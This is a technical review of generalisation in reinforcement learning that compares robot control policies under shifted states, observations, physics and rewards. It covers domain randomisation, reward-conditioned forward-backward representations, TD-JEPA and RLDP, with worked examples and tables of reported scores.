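$$G_c = \log_{10}\left(\frac{E_c}{\bar{E}_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

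A value of 1 means that the error is ten times larger than the training average.

Models that received the agent's coordinates and direction predicted much worse after the move. Models that received its direction and its distances to the nearest obstacle or wall on each side stayed considerably more accurate. The scaling of the coordinates helps explain the difference. Mesbah and Wu rescale positions from −26 to 130 onto the interval from −1 to 1, so the training room covers only a twelfth of that interval. A move of 26 cells puts every horizontal coordinate outside the range the network received in training.

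The distances, by contrast, are the same in the moved room as in the original. This follows from the choice of input, and Mesbah and Wu call this condition an optimistic reference. A model that received both coordinates and distances is more informative. In the other three rooms, where the layout also differs, its error was between those of the other two models. The distances alone were enough for better predictions, but the network had also learned to use the coordinates.

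None of these settings is continuous control, because the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. Only the inputs are real numbers. Mesbah and Wu also measured prediction error rather than return, and a model with a larger error may still rank the actions correctly. Their result gives a reason why a controller might fail after a move, but it does not show how much return the controller would lose.

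### Noise, physics and appearance

Many experiments on robustness change something other than the states. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) kept the distribution of starting states fixed and made four other changes to Walker2d, a standard simulation of a planar walker. They added noise to the sensor readings, added noise to the actions, or resampled the body mass, wind, friction and gravity, either at every time step or once per episode. They trained 12 policies for each condition and tested each policy for 20 episodes.

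At a noise scale of 0.4, policies trained without noise kept about a quarter of their return under sensor noise (938 out of 3,724) and under action noise (920 out of 3,679). With physics redrawn once per episode, they kept about two thirds (2,462 out of 3,725). A scale of 0.4 isn't comparable between a knee sensor and a torso's mass, so these figures don't show which change is worse in general. They are also weak evidence of how policies act in unfamiliar states, since new physics can make the usual torques wrong even in familiar poses.

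Policies that act on camera images can also face changes in appearance. RL-ViGen, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, trains policies in one visual setting and tests them in others without further training. Its Adroit test suite uses a simulated robot hand. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2026. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the six methods. PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on photographs, SGQN trains its network to rely on the pixels that matter for the task, and VRL3 had the highest success rate in training.

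| Method | Training (approximate) | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Moving background, easy | Moving background, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 66 | 56 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 66 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G scored nearly twice as high as SGQN under the hard colour change, but SGQN scored about three times as high as PIE-G under the hard camera change. Someone who tested only colour changes would therefore have chosen the wrong method for a robot with a loose camera mount. The easy versions would not have shown this difference, because the two methods were within three points of each other in all of them. Training scores would also have been a poor guide to robustness, since VRL3 scored highest in training and then failed completely when the colours changed.

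The training column is less reliable than the others because Wibowo and colleagues digitised RL-ViGen's published learning curves and averaged the last tenth of training. The percentage losses they calculated from these values are therefore approximate. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN appears in the test scores, so it doesn't depend on the training values. Wibowo and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

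They count fixed colours as part of the initial state, so by their definition PIE-G copes fairly well with initial-state shift. But the colour test doesn't show whether the hand can recover from an unfamiliar grip, because new colours don't change the positions of its fingers.

In RL-ViGen's driving tests in the CARLA simulator, policies trained on highways with two methods, SVEA and PIE-G, did far worse on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. SVEA's return was about 90 in training and 98 under mildly changed weather and lighting, but only 3.3 on the new roads. PIE-G's return fell from about 90 to 57 under mild weather changes and to 12 on the new roads. Wibowo and colleagues classify both tests as initial-state shift, but only the new roads put the car in situations that highway driving doesn't produce. Tunnels also look different from highways, so the new-road test doesn't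 isolate the effect of unfamiliar states.

### Training from more states

The simplest remedy for unfamiliar starting states is to train from more starting states. On Thrower, going from one training seed to five raised the return from −101 to −53, and going from five to 100 added only three more points. Zhang and colleagues drew all these training starts from the original range, not the widened one, so their results measure the benefit of more variety within a range rather than of a wider range.

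To widen the range of starting states by hand, an engineer needs to know which states are possible, because a randomly drawn set of joint angles might put a walker's foot below the floor. Weltevrede and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they introduced in *Explore-Go* (2024) and developed further in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024). At the start of each episode, a separate policy controls the agent and explores without trying to do the task. After a while, the policy in training takes over and learns as usual, and the training algorithm treats the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode.

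The exploring policy would often make a walker fall, so many episodes would begin with the walker on the floor. These states are all physically possible, because the walker reached them under the simulator's physics, and the engineer doesn't have to list them in advance.

The network needs an accurate estimate of the return that each action leads to from the states the robot reaches while exploring. Recording these states and adding them to the training data is not enough, because a brief visit provides little information about those returns. Starting an episode in one of these states lets the policy in training act from it until the end, so the algorithm learns what the policy's own actions achieve. This method requires extra simulation, because the exploration steps do not directly train the policy.

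*Explore-Go* argues that training on more of the reachable states can also help in states that the training environment can never produce. Its example is a small environment in which the background colour varies. Suppose that along the best routes, a certain colour always appears in states where the right move is down. A network trained only on those routes may learn to respond to the colour. If it also trains on the other reachable states where the right move is down, the same action is correct for several colours, so colour is no longer a useful cue. The policy is then less likely to make a mistake when the background is a colour that did not appear in training.

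Explore-Go did better than PPO in a toy task with unreachable test states. This supports the argument, but coloured backgrounds in a toy task are very different from a walker's joint angles. The argument also depends on what is new about the unreachable state. Varied practice can teach a network to ignore an irrelevant feature, but not a skill that no training state required, such as controlling a landing from three metres.

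### Inputs that stay the same

Another approach is to give the policy inputs that stay the same when irrelevant parts of the scene change. In FourRooms, this meant replacing coordinates with distances to the walls. An engineer first has to decide which differences don't matter and check that the policy can perform the task without the discarded information. If one end of the room had a slippery floor, a policy that received only distances could not distinguish the two ends and would need the coordinates.

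Engineers can't always choose such inputs by hand, so it would help if a network learned to ignore irrelevant differences by itself. Mesbah and Wu tested whether TD-MPC's internal codes do this. They trained simple linear classifiers to read the agent's direction and position from the codes in the training room, then applied them unchanged in other rooms. Neither classifier always worked in new rooms. The largest failures after a move occurred when the network had received absolute positions, even though a quarter turn means the same thing everywhere.

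This is unsurprising, since training in a single room doesn't teach the network to treat two rooms alike. Training in several rooms in different places might have, but Mesbah and Wu used only one. They leave open how a network should learn to discard irrelevant information without losing what it needs for prediction.

### Randomised noise and physics

When engineers can't predict the noise or physics a robot will meet, they often vary them during training. Varying simulator features such as mass or friction in this way is called domain randomisation. Zhao and colleagues compared PPO policies for Walker2d trained under default conditions with policies trained under each kind of variation at a scale of 0.2. They tested both groups at 0.2 and at 0.4, a stronger variation than either had trained on.

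| Variation in the test | Scale | Return after default training | Return after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Sensor noise | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Action noise | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Physics redrawn every step | 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Physics redrawn every step | 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Physics redrawn every episode | 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
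| Physics redrawn every episode | 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with action noise more than doubled the return at a scale of 0.4, and training with sensor noise raised it by more than a third. Varying the physics during training had no clear benefit. The standard deviations are in the hundreds, so the small differences in the last four rows are not evidence of an effect in either direction.

Among seven variants of PPO, those with higher training returns tended to be less robust in most of the tasks. On Walker2d, the correlation between training return and robustness to sensor noise was −0.76. Choosing the variant with the best training return may therefore mean choosing one of the least robust. Smaller networks, with 16 units per layer instead of 64, often did better in the changed conditions, as did policies trained with a bonus for varied actions. No single technique worked for every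 task and every kind of change.

A more recent comparison is more favourable to randomised physics than these 2019 experiments. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO either in one default environment or in 26 environments with different physics. They multiplied torso mass and floor friction by factors between 0.1 and 3 for three of their four robots, and varied mass and gravity for the fourth, an inverted pendulum. Training with randomised physics gave a higher average return on all four, and raised it from 622 to 1,260 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The results may differ from those of 2019 because of the size of the changes. A policy trained with a normal torso may still cope with a slightly heavier one, so varied training adds little, but it is less likely to cope with one three times as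 heavy.

### Changing the reward used in training

Usaratniwart and colleagues assume that an engineer can train in only one environment, and that the owners of other environments report only a policy's total score, not what the robot did. Domain randomisation can't use these scores, because PPO needs the individual states, actions and rewards. Their method, Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping (GERS), uses the scores to adjust the reward in the training environment.

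First, PPO trains a policy there for 30 million steps with the original reward. An evolutionary search algorithm then proposes 60 new rewards, each of which adds a different weighted sum of the state and action variables to the original one:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of normalised state and action variables, and $\nu$ is the list of weights the search adjusts. Sixty copies of the policy each train for 81,920 steps with one of these rewards. The algorithm then tests every copy in 25 environments with altered physics, using the original reward. The copy with the highest average score becomes the starting policy for the next round, and the search proposes new weights close to those that did well. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

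GERS thus deliberately creates a reward shift, since the policy trains on one reward and the engineer judges it by another. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal. The term GERS adds generally isn't potential-based, so it can change which behaviour is best in the training environment, as intended. For example, a small penalty on joint speed might lead to a slower gait that earns less reward on a normal floor but still works on a slippery one.

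The final tests used 100 new environments. The table gives the average return over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Robot | PPO, one environment | PPO, randomised physics | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

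GERS had a higher average than ordinary PPO on all four robots, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.00625. The lowest p-value that Usaratniwart and colleagues obtained was 0.0079, which is also the lowest their test can produce with five runs per method, even if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other. No result could have passed, so the lack of significance is not evidence that GERS has no effect.

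A more serious problem is that the new rewards may not have caused the improvement. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in every round, and training PPO repeatedly with the original reward would also produce some policies that happen to cope better with altered physics. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same selection with an unchanged reward to separate the two explanations. GERS also uses about 490 million training steps over 100 rounds, spread across 6,000 short runs, compared with 30 million for ordinary PPO and 50 million for randomised physics. Ordinary PPO had stopped improving by 30 million steps, so extra training alone would probably not have made it match GERS.

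The policies also had limits outside the range of physics used in the search. They still did well on most robots when one parameter was raised above three times its normal value, but their returns dropped sharply when both were raised far above that. These results all concern dynamics shift, and GERS has no step that starts the robot in unfamiliar positions.

### A policy that observes only its reward

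Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, go beyond choosing better inputs and remove observations altogether. Their policy receives only its past actions and the rewards that followed. For example, the policy might control a point that earns more reward as it nears a target. If a step to the right lowers the reward, the target is probably to the left. After a few steps in different directions, the policy has enough information to head for the target without ever receiving its own position.

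The policy needs memory, so Byrd and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They train it with PPO and also push its actions towards those of an expert policy that does receive the full state. In its training environment, the trained policy reached 95% of a state-based policy's performance when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% in car racing.

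These losses grow with the number of dimensions, because a single number per step provides less information about the full state. The policy reached 99% of the best possible reward when the point moved along a line, 88% in four dimensions, and 57% in six. A walker's state has more than six dimensions, so the method may not work for it at all.

Changes in appearance have no direct effect on a policy that receives no image. When Byrd and colleagues swapped the colours, the average score on the pole task went from 759 to 755. On the racing task it fell from 775 to 716, which is well within the noise given standard deviations above 200. These results follow from the design, so they are only a weak test of it. The same racing policy also worked without further training in a three-dimensional version of the track, and it drove a simulated Stretch robot, a small mobile platform, through scans of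 two real buildings.

The policy needs a dense reward at every step of the test, meaning one that changes gradually with the robot's situation. If the reward came only at the goal, the policy would have no useful information for most of the episode. In the building scans, Byrd and colleagues computed the reward from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints. A real robot would need a localisation system to do this, and if it knew its position, it might not need a policy that works without observations.

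A camera may be able to supply the reward instead. For a version of the pole task, Byrd and colleagues collected 100,000 images and trained one network to estimate the reward from them and another to estimate the full state. Replacing the true values with these estimates lowered the state-based policy's score from 915 to 189, about the same as random actions, but lowered the reward-based policy's score only from 836 to 736. Estimating the reward, a single number, accurately enough to balance the pole took much less data than estimating the five numbers that make up the state. But the reward estimator has to be trained on images from the new setting, so the combined system needs data from that setting even though the policy doesn't.

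Byrd and colleagues kept the states, physics and reward the same to isolate observation shift, so they did not test the policy in unfamiliar states. Their design also makes the policy unusually sensitive to reward shift. In the racing task, the reward is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the next waypoint, multiplied by the cosine of the car's heading error. Halving every reward would not change the best way to drive, and an ordinary policy would drive exactly as before. But this policy would receive the low rewards it normally gets when the car is off course, so it would probably steer to correct an error that isn't there.

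## Can a policy follow a reward it never trained on?

The racing policy in *Reward as Observation* received its rewards one at a time while it drove. Most methods for following new rewards instead give the policy a description of the whole reward function before the episode begins. Such a policy is called reward-conditioned, and what it has to generalise over depends on the form of the description.

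### Three ways to describe a reward

The simplest way to describe a reward to a policy is with a parameter. For example, a walker can train at target speeds between 1 and 3 metres per second, with the target as an extra input, and then be given a target of 2.5 or 4. The policy has to generalise over only one number, and training can cover the range of that number densely. HyperZero does this by generating the weights of a policy network from such parameters. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Jeen's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a thermostat that trains with a setpoint of 22°C and then has to hold 18°C. The drawback is that the engineer fixes the family of rewards in advance, so changing the target speed can't specify a different task, such as a flip.

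A goal state is a more flexible description. The reward is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the policy has to generalise over states, and any recorded state can serve as a training goal. Hindsight experience replay uses this to produce rewards for recordings that have none. It treats the last state of a trajectory as the goal and labels the earlier steps accordingly. But Jeen points out that goal-reaching methods have no principled way to handle dense rewards. For example, a walker that must keep moving at 1 metre per second cannot complete its task by reaching a particular state.

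The most general way to describe a new reward is to compute it for a sample of recorded states and give the method the state-reward pairs. These pairs can describe any reward that depends on the state. The method has to generalise from the sampled states to the rest of the state space, and from the rewards it trained on to the new one.

### Successor features

Labelled states become useful once there is a quick way to turn them into action values. Successor features provide one. Choose a list of $d$ features $\phi(s)$ that describe a state, such as the torso's height and forward speed, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

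$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})^\top w \,\Big|\, s,a\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s,a\Big].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the expectation. The remaining factor, $\psi^\pi$, is the expected discounted sum of the features under the policy. It depends on the physics and the policy's behaviour, but not on the reward. Once an algorithm has learned $\psi^\pi$, it can evaluate the policy under any new weights with one dot product.

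Take the point on a line again, but this time the reward has no penalty for effort, so the point can move any distance in one step. The discount factor is 0.9. Let the features of position $x$ be $(1, x, x^2)$. A reward of $-(x-g)^2$, which is highest at the target $g$, then has the weights $(-g^2, 2g, -1)$. Starting at 0, the point could stay there, move to 1 and stay, or move to 2 and stay. The discounts add up to 10, so the successor features of these three plans are $(10,0,0)$, $(10,10,10)$ and $(10,20,40)$. For a target at 1, the weights are $(-1,2,-1)$ and the plans' values are $-10$, $0$ and $-10$. For a target at 2, the weights are $(-4,4,-1)$, and the same successor features give values of $-40$, $-10$ and $0$ without any new experience.

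Now suppose that nobody supplies the weights, only three labelled positions: a reward of $-4$ at $x=-1$, $-1$ at $x=0$, and $-1$ at $x=2$. The label at zero gives the first weight, $w_0=-1$. The other two labels give $-w_1+w_2=-3$ and $2w_1+4w_2=0$, so $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. The reward must be $-1+2x-x^2$, or $-(x-1)^2$, and the target is at 1, a position that was not in the sample. With more labels than features, least-squares regression does the same job:

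$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top w\big)^2 .$$

The labelled states have to be varied enough to determine the weights. If the sample contained only positions 0 and 1, with rewards $-1$ and 0, any weights with $w_0=-1$ and $w_1+w_2=1$ would fit perfectly. These include the correct weights, but also $(-1,1,0)$, which reward the point for moving right forever.

### Combining old policies

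Evaluating old policies under a new reward is not yet a policy for that reward. Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, builds one from a library of old policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j \psi^{\pi_j}(s,a)^\top w .$$

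The result can be better than every policy in the library. Suppose the library contains one policy that goes to 0 and stays there and another that goes to 2 and stays there, and the new target is 1. Starting from 0, each has a return of $-10$. Moving to 1 first and then following either policy is worth $-9$, because the first step has a reward of 0, and no other first move is worth more. Once the point is at 1, staying for one more step is worth more than leaving, and this is true at every later step. The point therefore stays at 1 and its return is 0, the best possible, even though neither old policy ever stops there.

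With exact values, the combined policy is never worse than the best policy in the library. Switching to the best old policy in each state can't reduce the return, and the option to switch again later can only add to it. The regret bound follows from the one for a single old policy, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Two rewards with weights $w$ and $w_j$ differ in any state by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Barreto and colleagues also allow for an error of up to $\delta$ in the estimated values, and their bound is

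$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w-w_j\rVert + \delta\Big).$$

A library therefore guarantees a good result only if it includes a policy for a similar reward. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the point in the example can move only between 0 and 2, the bound on regret is about 205, although the actual regret is zero.

### Forward-backward representations

Someone still has to choose the features and the library. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, learn both from recorded movements without any rewards. They start from the successor measure, the discounted count of future visits to each part of the state space, here counted from the next state onwards. The value of an action is the reward in each state, weighted by this count:

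$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \int M^\pi(s,a,ds')\,r(s').$$

Learning $M$ directly would mean learning a function of every pair of start and destination. The method instead approximates it with two networks that each output a list of $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds').$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, and $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that selects one policy $\pi_z$ from a continuous family. The forward network $F$ summarises where the robot will go after action $a$ if it follows $\pi_z$. The backward network $B$ summarises a state $s'$ as a destination. The dot product of their outputs is large if the robot will often visit $s'$.

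Substituting the approximation into the formula for the value gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \int B(s')\,r(s')\,\rho(ds') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)B(s)\big].$$

The whole reward function has shrunk to $z_r$, the average of $B$ over the recorded states, weighted by their rewards. The method uses this same list to select the policy, so that each policy in the family specialises in the rewards whose embedding is its own $z$:

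$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z .$$

Each training step takes a randomly chosen $z$ and a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, and makes two updates. The first raises the predicted visits to $s'$ and moves the predictions for all other states towards $\gamma$ times the predictions from $s'$. The second adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher $F^\top z$. At test time, the tester labels a sample of recorded states with rewards, averages to get $z_r$, and runs $\pi_{z_r}$ without training the networks further.

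If the factorisation were exact and each $\pi_z$ were optimal for its own $z$, this procedure would return an optimal policy for every reward, as *TD-JEPA* notes for its own version of the result. In practice, a short list of numbers can't represent every visitation pattern of a walker exactly, so the policy will be suboptimal for some rewards.

Although the policy never trained on the test reward, it trained on many random values of $z$, each of which represents a reward. If $z_r$ lies among these values, the test reward is new but within the range that training covered, like a target speed of 2.5 for a walker trained on speeds from 1 to 3.

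Two recent methods keep this structure but learn the features differently. TD-JEPA trains a network to predict successor features, which here are the features of the states that each policy $\pi_z$ will visit over the long run. The method fits the reward by regression on 50 learned features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* proposes a simpler method, RLDP, which learns features by predicting the features of the next few states from the recorded actions. A "behavioral foundation model" is a family of policies like the one above, pretrained to serve many rewards.

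### Scores on new rewards

*TD-JEPA* reports the broadest recent comparison, with 65 tasks. Some come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, and follow the usual protocol of pretraining on exploratory recordings from four robots. The maximum score for an episode of these tasks is 1,000. The OGBench tasks, which involve mazes and object manipulation, are scored as success or failure. The table compares TD-JEPA with forward-backward representations (FB), first with the robot's state as the policy's input and then with camera images.

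| Test | TD-JEPA, state | FB, state | TD-JEPA, images | FB, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 785 | 812 | 739 | 324 |
| Cheetah | 689 | 673 | 706 | 622 |
| Quadruped | 691 | 596 | 627 | 475 |
| Point mass | 479 | 513 | 444 | 403 |
| Average of the four | 661 | 648 | 629 | 456 |
| OGBench, % success | 38.0 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 39.9 |

The two methods perform about equally when given the robot's state as input, but the newer one is far better at learning the four robots' tasks from images. OGBench results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. With state input, TD-JEPA succeeded in 70% of attempts in one medium-sized maze but in under 4% of attempts at rearranging two cubes.

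These results are slightly optimistic. Training did not use the test rewards, but the experimenters tried several settings of each method and, for each robot, reported the setting that scored best on those rewards.

RLDP's results on 16 tasks with the same four robots show which rewards are hard. With 512 features, it averaged 586, compared with 576 for FB and 170 for a version with random, untrained features. Its scores on individual tasks varied much more than the averages of the trained methods:

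| Robot | Task and score |
|---|---|
| Walker | stand 890, walk 780, flip 493, run 334 |
| Cheetah | walk backward 822, walk 593, run backward 171, run 157 |
| Quadruped | stand 795, jump 733, walk 465, run 457 |
| Point mass | top left 890, bottom left 805, top right 795, bottom right 193 |

FB's average is less certain than it looks, because the RLDP paper reports FB's score on the walker's flip task as 977 in one comparison and 206 in another. The second comparison used a different number of features, but nothing else in the results suggests that this could explain such a large gap. Implementation also matters about as much as the choice of method. *TD-JEPA* reports a separate run of RLDP that averaged 724 on the walker, 100 points more than in the RLDP paper.

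### Compared with policies trained on each reward

TD-JEPA averages 661 out of a possible 1,000, so a reference policy could do at most 339 points better. The actual gap is smaller, because on some tasks even a policy trained for that reward would stay well below 1,000. *TD-JEPA* compares its policies directly with TD3, a standard algorithm that trains on one reward at a time, but only as learning curves on each robot's hardest task, which was running for the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped.

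Tests on D4RL, a collection of recordings from partly and fully trained robots, come closer to answering this question with numbers. D4RL scores are normally scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained on the reward being scored gets 100. The "medium" recordings come from one partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" recordings add expert behaviour to them.

| Recordings | FB | RLDP |
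|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39 | 49 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 52 | 86 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 45 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55 | 77 |
| Walker2d, medium | 44 | 84 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 60 | 104 |

RLDP averaged 74 and FB 49, so RLDP fell about a quarter short of an expert and FB about half. The RLDP paper reports a significant advantage over FB in all six cases, but that can't be right for Hopper with medium recordings, where the means differ by 1.2 points and the standard deviations are about 13 and 7.

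This is an easy test of following a new reward, because the policies that produced the recordings were trained on the same reward used in the test. The recordings therefore already contain the right kind of behaviour. Every method compared also had a training term that pulled the policy towards the recorded actions. A policy that ignored the reward and copied the recordings would score fairly well too, so the results are better evidence about learning from narrow data than about following a reward.

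The RLDP paper also tests a simulated human body on 45 tasks and compares the scores with those of an "oracle". This oracle is another policy family trained without task rewards, with the help of recorded human motion, so it wasn't trained on each task either. RLDP scored 251 to the oracle's 261 on one forward-movement task, but 3 to the oracle's 41 on a headstand.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

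Regression returns weights even when no weights fit the reward. Suppose the point on the line should go to either $-1$ or $1$, with the reward $-(x^2-1)^2$. At positions $-2,-1,0,1,2$ the labels are $-9,0,-1,0,-9$. The best fit with the features $(1,x,x^2)$ is $1.06-2.43x^2$, which is highest at 0. A policy that is optimal for the fitted reward goes to 0 and receives $-1$ at every step there, when it could receive 0 at either target. The policy was trained at all five positions and the physics is unchanged, so this is only a failure to generalize across rewards. Adding $x^4$ to the features would help, but more training from unusual starting positions would not.

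TD-JEPA and RLDP compute their features from the state alone, so they can't directly represent the large class of rewards that depend on the action, such as a penalty on torque. Their features would not reflect the change in effort weight that made the old rule's total penalty 52% too high in the earlier example.

Learned features can also become too similar. When the network in the RLDP experiments was trained only to predict future features, the features of different states grew more alike during training. If two states have identical features, they must receive the same fitted reward, even if the tester wants their rewards to differ. Adding a penalty that kept the features distinct raised the average return, which is evidence that the policies had been limited by how few rewards the features could express.

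Another weakness is that two rewards with the same best policy can produce different inferred weights. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, as Ng and colleagues showed, but it does change the inferred weights unless the features can represent a constant. *TD-JEPA* adds 1 to every OGBench reward before inferring the weights and reports that this significantly improves the results. One likely reason is that goal rewards are often $-1$ at every step until the goal, so the regression mostly fits that constant. After the shift, only the goal has a nonzero reward. An experimenter who skipped this step could wrongly conclude that the policy can't reach goals when the problem is in the reward labels.

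### Missing experience

Poor recordings cause a different failure, in which FB overestimates the value of actions. FB estimates what would happen after actions chosen by its own policies, including actions that nobody recorded. The data can't correct an estimate that is too high for an unrecorded action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In experiments on a point mass in a maze, Jeen found that FB's predicted values rose as the recordings became fewer and less varied, while its actual returns were low.

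Jeen illustrates the cause by removing every leftward action from a set of recordings and trying to get FB policies that reach two goals. The remaining actions were enough to reach both, but FB overestimated the value of the missing ones and reached neither. A more conservative version, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions for every $z$, reached both. Jeen had studied this problem with Tom Bewley and Jonathan Cullen in a 2024 paper, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*. In the thesis, the conservative versions outperformed ordinary FB by more as the sets of recordings got smaller.

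Testing with new rewards reveals a problem that already existed. The goals were clear and the features could represent them, but the policy had not reliably learned where its actions lead.

The RLDP paper proves a bound that separates the sources of regret better than most:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{D\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L}{1-\sqrt{L/\lambda}}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

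$L$ is the training loss for the features, which must be below $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty that keeps them distinct. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss from a policy that doesn't quite choose the best-valued action. $D$ measures how differently the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ visit states and actions, relative to the recordings. Like the ratio $C$ in the earlier bounds, it has no finite value if the recordings lack a movement that the optimal policy needs. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The proof doesn't cover the point with two targets, even with perfect training.

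Running may score poorly for two reasons. Exploratory recordings probably contain many stumbles and slow movements but few fast strides, so a reward for running may lead to an induced state shift. The features may also represent high speeds poorly. In the RLDP paper, choosing the best number of features for each robot, with the same recordings, raised the cheetah's score for walking from 593 to 895 and for walking backward from 822 to 985. Missing recordings therefore can't explain most of the original shortfall in walking. The score for running rose only from 157 to 236, and for running backward from 171 to 322, so the cause of those low scores remains unclear.

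Another experiment in Jeen's thesis separates the causes of failure within a single method. He added random noise to the walker's states and fed them to different parts of FB. If only the backward network receives the noisy states, the embedding of the reward is wrong, so the walker carries out the wrong task even though its policy receives accurate states. If only the forward network and the policy receive them, the task is right but the policy acts on inaccurate states. The noise makes this an observation shift, but the same approach would work for other faults. A tester could replace the inferred $z$ with a hand-picked one known to produce good running. If the walker then runs well, the inferred $z$ was at fault. If no $z$ makes it run, the family of policies lacks the skill.

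### Changed physics

These methods handle new rewards by storing what each policy will do, so their predictions depend on the physics. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained FB on a mix of recordings from environments with different physics, without any input identifying the environment. In one of their examples, walls and doors change places between episodes, so the quickest route to the goal from the same cell goes left in one layout and right in another. FB learns the average of the two futures, and the resulting policy suits neither layout.

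Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, lets the robot explore the new environment for one episode without rewards. A transformer network turns the resulting transitions into a short description of the physics, which becomes an extra input to the forward network. Rotation-FB also chooses each training $z$ close to this description, so that policies for different physics occupy different regions of $z$ space and interfere less. For comparison, they gave another version, Oracle-ID, the environment's identity number.

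The table shows average scores on two tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot has to walk forward in wind, with 16 wind directions in training and four new ones in the test. In the second, a point mass moves through mazes with changing walls.

| Method | Wind, training | Wind, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 390 | 250 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Oracle-ID | 780 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
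| Belief-FB | 680 | 550 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 740 | 640 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

FB scored half as much as Oracle-ID in winds that both had trained on, so new winds can't have caused that part of the loss. FB had relevant experience but couldn't identify which part of it applied. Oracle-ID did best in the training winds, but its score fell to 50 in new winds because it had never received their identity numbers before and couldn't use them. A description based on how the robot moved worked in both training and new winds.

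The reward stayed the same throughout the wind test, so these are dynamics failures. They matter for tests of new rewards because they are easy to mistake for reward failures. A tester who moved a robot from the laboratory to a windy yard and asked it for a new gait on the same day might blame the new reward for a loss that the wind had caused. Rotation-FB would recover much of that loss, but it would not help with a reward that isn't linear in the features, a restriction that Bobrin and colleagues say their methods inherit from FB. The methods also rely on random exploration in the new environment, which the researchers expect could fail in more complex environments, and an exploratory trajectory shorter than a full episode gave poor results.

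### A little practice with the new reward

A short period of learning after the reward changes may recover some of the loss. The least demanding approach keeps all the networks fixed and searches for a better $z$ by trying different values and measuring the return. In the example of the point with two targets, this search would recover all of the loss. The inferred weights sent the point to 0, but the weights for a target at 1 already produce a perfect policy for the true reward.

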